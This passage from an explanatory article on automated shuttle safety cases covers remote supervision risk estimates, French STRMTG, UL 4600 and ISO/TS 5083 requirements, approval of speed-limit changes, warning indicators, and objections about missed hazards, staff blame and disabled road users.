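If a person also watches continuously and catches half the missed exits in time, the harm from missed exits falls to one event per 20 million km, and the total falls by a third, to one event per 10 million km. The watcher prevents one harmful event per 20 million km, which takes about 1.7 million hours of watching at an average of 12 km/h.

Catching half of the missed exits would also be difficult. The shuttle misses an exit only once per million km, or about once in 83,000 hours of driving. Someone who watched one shuttle for 1,700 hours a year would wait 49 years on average to see a miss. Mackworth's volunteers had far more signals to detect and still missed many of them.

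The result changes if the shuttle is worse at detecting its exits:

| Exits missed | Distance per harmful event, no watcher | Distance per harmful event, watcher catches half | Driving time between missed exits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 1,000 | 6.7 million km | 10 million km | 83,000 hours |
| One in 100 | 950,000 km | 1.8 million km | 8,300 hours |
| One in ten | 100,000 km | 200,000 km | 830 hours |

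Continuous monitoring is most valuable in the bottom row, where it prevents one harmful event per 200,000 km. An operator that doesn't know which row describes its shuttle should keep monitoring continuously until it finds out.

French assessors following the guide would give this watcher no credit. STRMTG reduces the estimated risk according to how often the people involved, including remote staff, could avoid the accident. It divides the risk by 10 if they could avoid it at least 90 times in 100, and by 100 if they could avoid it more than 99 times in 100. Below 90, it makes no reduction. This understates the benefit of a watcher who catches half, but it stops an operator from justifying an unreliable machine by adding a person who often fails to prevent accidents.

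#### Why simple multiplication can mislead

The multiplication is right only if each fraction applies to the events left over from the step before. Suppose all the missed exits happen in sudden heavy rain. The average is still one miss in 1,000 exits. But on a wet road the shuttle takes longer to stop, and its sensors detect pedestrians late, so perhaps half the missed exits cause harm instead of one in ten. Missed exits then cause harm once per 2 million km, five times the first estimate. A remote watcher would probably catch fewer than half of the missed exits, since the rain would blur the camera pictures too.

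The estimate for wrong answers has the same problem. It assumes that the shuttle rejects nine in ten of them, but if the shuttle asked because it couldn't detect side traffic, it may be unable to reject any. If all its requests were like that, harmful events from wrong answers would be ten times as frequent, also one per 2 million km.

The "one in ten" for harm from missed exits is also questionable. A shuttle that doesn't detect its exit keeps driving, so it will probably meet a pedestrian eventually. Where a dangerous situation has no natural end, STRMTG tells analysts to assume that the circumstances needed for an accident will occur. They could then keep the "one in ten" only with good evidence that people would avoid at least 90 per cent of the accidents. Otherwise, the estimate for missed exits rises to one harmful event per million km.

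STRMTG also lets analysts add up the failure rates of different functions only if those functions are independent, which they have to check in the system's design. It assigns no rate to human and organizational errors, which operators have to reduce through procedures, staff management and audits. Omitting a rate is sensible because a figure such as one wrong answer in 200 depends heavily on how the shuttle words its questions. A rough figure still helps set priorities. In the first estimate, wrong answers cause a third of the harm, so improving the shuttle's detection alone would not reduce that third.

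### What the standards ask for

UL 4600 covers vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision. According to UL, it prescribes the topics that a safety case must address. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* explains that the standard provides criteria for assessing safety cases but doesn't dictate how a case must be structured. An operator could therefore organize its case around the seven claims above.

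The safety case would then have to look for what the requirements leave out. UL Standards & Engagement's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* calls its requirements "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" and expects design teams to add to its lists of points to consider. Its scope includes foreseeable misuse and physical attacks, so a case should cover someone who damages a sensor or blocks a door for fun. According to UL, the third edition also added requirements for what a vehicle does after an incident. For a shuttle, one question is whether it might move while an injured person is underneath.

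**ISO/TS 5083**, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025), gives guidance on Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles, including buses, from design until after they enter service. It has clauses on choosing an acceptable level of risk, monitoring vehicles in the field and managing changes during operation.

Another clause covers assumptions about things outside the ADS, which are especially important for envelope supervision. A manufacturer might assume that a supervisor answers within two minutes, or that somebody trims the hedge at the junction. These assumptions hold only if the operator or the town knows about them and has agreed to do the work. STRMTG similarly asks for a list of requirements for equipment outside the shuttle system, such as an existing traffic light, and someone has to verify that each one is met.

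UL 4600 and ISO/TS 5083 overlap, and an operator can use both. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) describes them as complementary.

The French safety demonstration starts from the GAME principle (*globalement au moins équivalent*), which requires the new service to be at least as safe overall as the existing one or comparable services. If no suitable comparison or standard exists, engineers carry out a detailed risk analysis. They trace each possible accident back to its causes and each possible malfunction forward to its effects. Any risk found in one direction must also be analysed in the other.

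Where accident data are good enough, the engineers set separate targets for fatal and non-fatal accidents. For collisions, the benchmark is a competent and careful driver, which STRMTG makes stricter because bus drivers are professionals. This is a better comparison for a shuttle than the average motorist. The engineers then subtract the share of accidents whose causes they can't sensibly quantify, such as mechanical failures and human errors, and divide the rest of the target among the system's functions. Experts first estimate the subtracted share, and service data should later correct it. Until then, the estimate is a weak point, because an error in it changes the target for every function.

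Approved independent bodies assess new systems and substantial modifications, and audit services in operation (STRMTG, *Mission de l’organisme qualifié agréé pour l’évaluation de la sécurité*, 2025). Their approval lasts five years and can cover seven fields, including cybersecurity, road behaviour and the operator's safety management (STRMTG, 2026).

For a small shuttle operator, the French method is probably the most useful of the three, because it has to end with a safety case for one complete system on one route. A good safety case for the vehicle alone doesn't show that it can stop safely outside a particular school.

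### Who may raise a speed limit?

Suppose the campus operator wants to raise the speed limit alongside the parked cars from 15 to 20 km/h. If this stretch is 200 m long, the change saves 12 seconds a lap.

Raising the shuttle's speed from 15 to 20 km/h lengthens its stopping distance under normal braking from 7 m to 12 m, but the shuttle can confirm only 10 m of clear road. To stop in time, it would have to brake harder, which could throw a standing passenger to the floor. An operator that calculated only the emergency stopping distance, 6.8 m at 20 km/h, might miss this risk. A collision at full speed would also involve 78 per cent more energy.

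#### Approval and evidence

A remote supervisor should be able to lower a limit at once, for example when roadworks appear, because waiting for approval could be dangerous. Raising a limit should take longer and involve more people. A route engineer could propose the change, and a safety engineer who isn't responsible for the timetable could approve or refuse it.

In France, any change that alters the safety assessment is a substantial modification, which an approved body must assess. Raising this limit would probably count, since it changes both the likelihood and the severity of a collision.

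The reviewer needs new stopping calculations for a full shuttle on a wet road, and replays of recorded trips at the higher speed to show whether the sensors detect pedestrians early enough. The reviewer also has to check every limit that depends on speed, including following distances and the permitted position error. If the change passes, one shuttle could run at the new speed, first empty and then with seated passengers, with the conditions for ending the trial written down beforehand.

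The reviewer should compare each proposed speed limit with the one in the original safety case, not only with the current limit. Four successive increases of 5 per cent would take the shuttle from 15 to more than 18 km/h, though each might look too small to matter.

#### Undoing it

The operator should keep the previous settings ready to restore and give each new limit an expiry date. If nobody renews the approval by then, the previous limit returns. Each trip record should include the settings version so engineers can compare trips before and after the change.

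The shuttle should load new settings only when parked, and load them into the planning software and the independent checker together. If the planning software has the new 20 km/h limit and the checker still has the old one, the checker might brake sharply every time the shuttle reaches the parked cars. Before restoring an old limit, staff need to check that it suits the current software and road layout.

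Temporary reductions also need an end date, but the limit should be raised only after checking that the hazard has gone. A limit that returned to 20 km/h automatically on Monday would be dangerous if the roadworks lasted until Thursday.

### Warning measures

The operator should link each warning measure to one of the claims, so that a bad result shows which part of the argument may be wrong. The thresholds below are examples for a service that drives 1,000 km a week with the exit and request rates used above.

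| Measure | When to investigate | What may be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Detected exits from the envelope | Five in a week, or none in five weeks | The route has changed, or detection has got worse |
| Exits found only afterwards | One | The shuttle misses exits more often than claimed |
| Hard stops with no hazard | Twice the usual monthly number | A sensor is dirty, or a rule is too strict |
| Stops in a no-stop zone | One | The shuttle can't always choose a safe place |
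| Wrong answers found in review | Three in ten weeks | The questions, video or training are poor |
| Waits longer than a minute | More than one request in 20 | There are too few staff or too many requests |
| Changes made without approval | One | Staff are bypassing the review |
| Hazards reported by outsiders but absent from the logs | One | The shuttle or the data collection is missing something |

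If exits happen at random and average one a week, five or more will occur in about one week in 270. The chance of recording none in five weeks is about 0.7 per cent, so a long gap also deserves attention because the shuttle may have stopped detecting its exits.

At one missed exit per million km, this service would have one about every 19 years, and the chance of one in the first year would be about 5 per cent. An operator that finds one that early should assume the claimed rate is wrong until it has evidence otherwise, and bring back continuous monitoring or suspend the service in the meantime.

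Engineers have to look for times when the shuttle left its limits without detecting it, because the shuttle won't report them. They can run recorded sensor data through slower, more accurate software, or compare the shuttle's records with footage from a roadside camera. They could also create a fault on an empty shuttle, for example by partly covering its lidar, and check that the measures respond.

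Some of this information also has to go outside the company. STRMTG's *Traitement des événements intéressant la sécurité des STRA* (2026) covers how French services must handle safety events, and its *Guide d’application relatif à la mission de l’organisme qualifié agréé* (2022) provides for an annual safety audit. According to the French Ministry for Transportation, EU rules for fully automated vehicles require incident reports to cover interactions with remote staff after major failures.

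### Objections to the safety case

#### Nobody can list every hazard

Writing about robotaxis, Koopman asks what other critical hazards companies have missed if their vehicles could pass stopped school buses, and how a company would learn of such violations before outsiders exposed them. Most of the reports came from Austin because school buses there have enforcement cameras. Reports in Atlanta depended on people who happened to see a violation.

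A fixed route shortens the list of hazards, and an operator can keep adding to it. Continental recorded every safety-critical event in a database and updated its safety assessment afterwards. It also gave staff, passengers and vulnerable road users a way to reach an emergency team at any time. But these measures deal with a new hazard only after it has appeared once.

A better response is to keep watching a sample of trips. Staff could watch one trip in 50 from start to finish, in short stints, to look for behaviour that doesn't show up in the shuttle's own records. They would be auditing the service, and the safety case would not rely on them to prevent a collision. They might find problems like the stop in the yellow box in Punggol, which a safety operator reported.

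Koopman argues that if Waymo's school bus violations were new in autumn 2025, its earlier safe miles apparently came from different software and did not predict how its vehicles would behave around school buses. He also counts two failed attempts to fix the problem. After each update, a shuttle operator should therefore repeat the tests behind every claim the update could affect, and require evidence that any fix worked.

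A commenter on Koopman's article asks whether rare failures are worth accepting if automated vehicles cause far fewer deaths and injuries overall. That reduction would be a good reason to run a service, but a poor reason to leave a known fault in place when a simple limit, such as waiting until the school bus has gone, would avoid it.

#### Companies will want wider limits

An operator earns more if its shuttles drive faster and keep running in the rain. Koopman asks whether people outside the company should help decide when it stops operating. He suggests something like penalty points for automated vehicles, which would force a company to suspend operations or avoid certain conditions after repeated dangerous driving.

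Independent approval and expiry dates reduce the pressure on the safety engineer to relax the limits, but they don't remove it, because the operator pays the engineer's salary. The authority that approves the route should hold a copy of the limits and the conditions for suspending service, so that the operator can't quietly relax them after a bad month.

#### Staff may get the blame

Transport unions have good reason to ask who takes the blame when a shuttle hits somebody while its supervisor is answering a request from another shuttle. If the employer says the supervisor should have noticed, it is relying on continuous monitoring after telling the authority that the shuttles didn't need it.

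The safety case should therefore state which events staff are not expected to notice and show that they can do the tasks it assigns them. STRMTG requires that remote staff can see the vehicle's surroundings well enough to do their work, and that their controls approve a manoeuvre only through a deliberate action. If an incident involves a cyclist whom the picture was too poor to show, the investigation should concentrate on the image quality.

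Staff who fear punishment may also hide the mistakes that the warning measures are meant to find. *Maintaining a Healthy Safety Culture in Autonomous Vehicle Development and Operations* (2026) explores how UL 4600 and its safety indicators could support a "just culture", in which people can report honest errors without punishment. An agreement between the employer and the union would make the promise not to punish them more credible.

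These replies don't answer a union's objection to losing jobs, which is a question for employers and governments. But when a shuttle no longer has an attendant, the safety case has to account for everything that person did, including helping passengers get out in a fire.

#### An average can hide who is at risk

A service could be safer than a bus overall but more dangerous for disabled people. The GAME principle compares overall levels of safety, so fewer collisions between vehicles might offset more injuries among wheelchair users.

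Estimates based on pedestrians moving out of the way are especially unreliable for people who can't see or hear an electric shuttle coming. The athlete whom Toyota's shuttle hit in Tokyo was visually impaired. STRMTG tells analysts to consider people's age and physical abilities when they judge whether an accident is avoidable. It also allows separate targets for particular types of accident when the data are good enough. If the data aren't good enough, an operator could at least test the shuttle with people who use white canes, wheelchairs and walking frames, and set its clearances to suit them.

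Evacuation needs the same attention. STRMTG requires that passengers be able to leave the vehicle in every foreseeable situation, and it specifically mentions people with reduced mobility who are travelling alone. But its guide doesn't cover the legal duty to make the service accessible, so a shuttle with no ramp could pass the safety assessment partly because no wheelchair user can get on board. The operator should involve disability groups before choosing the vehicle, because a ramp or a wheelchair restraint that passengers can use alone is hard to add later.
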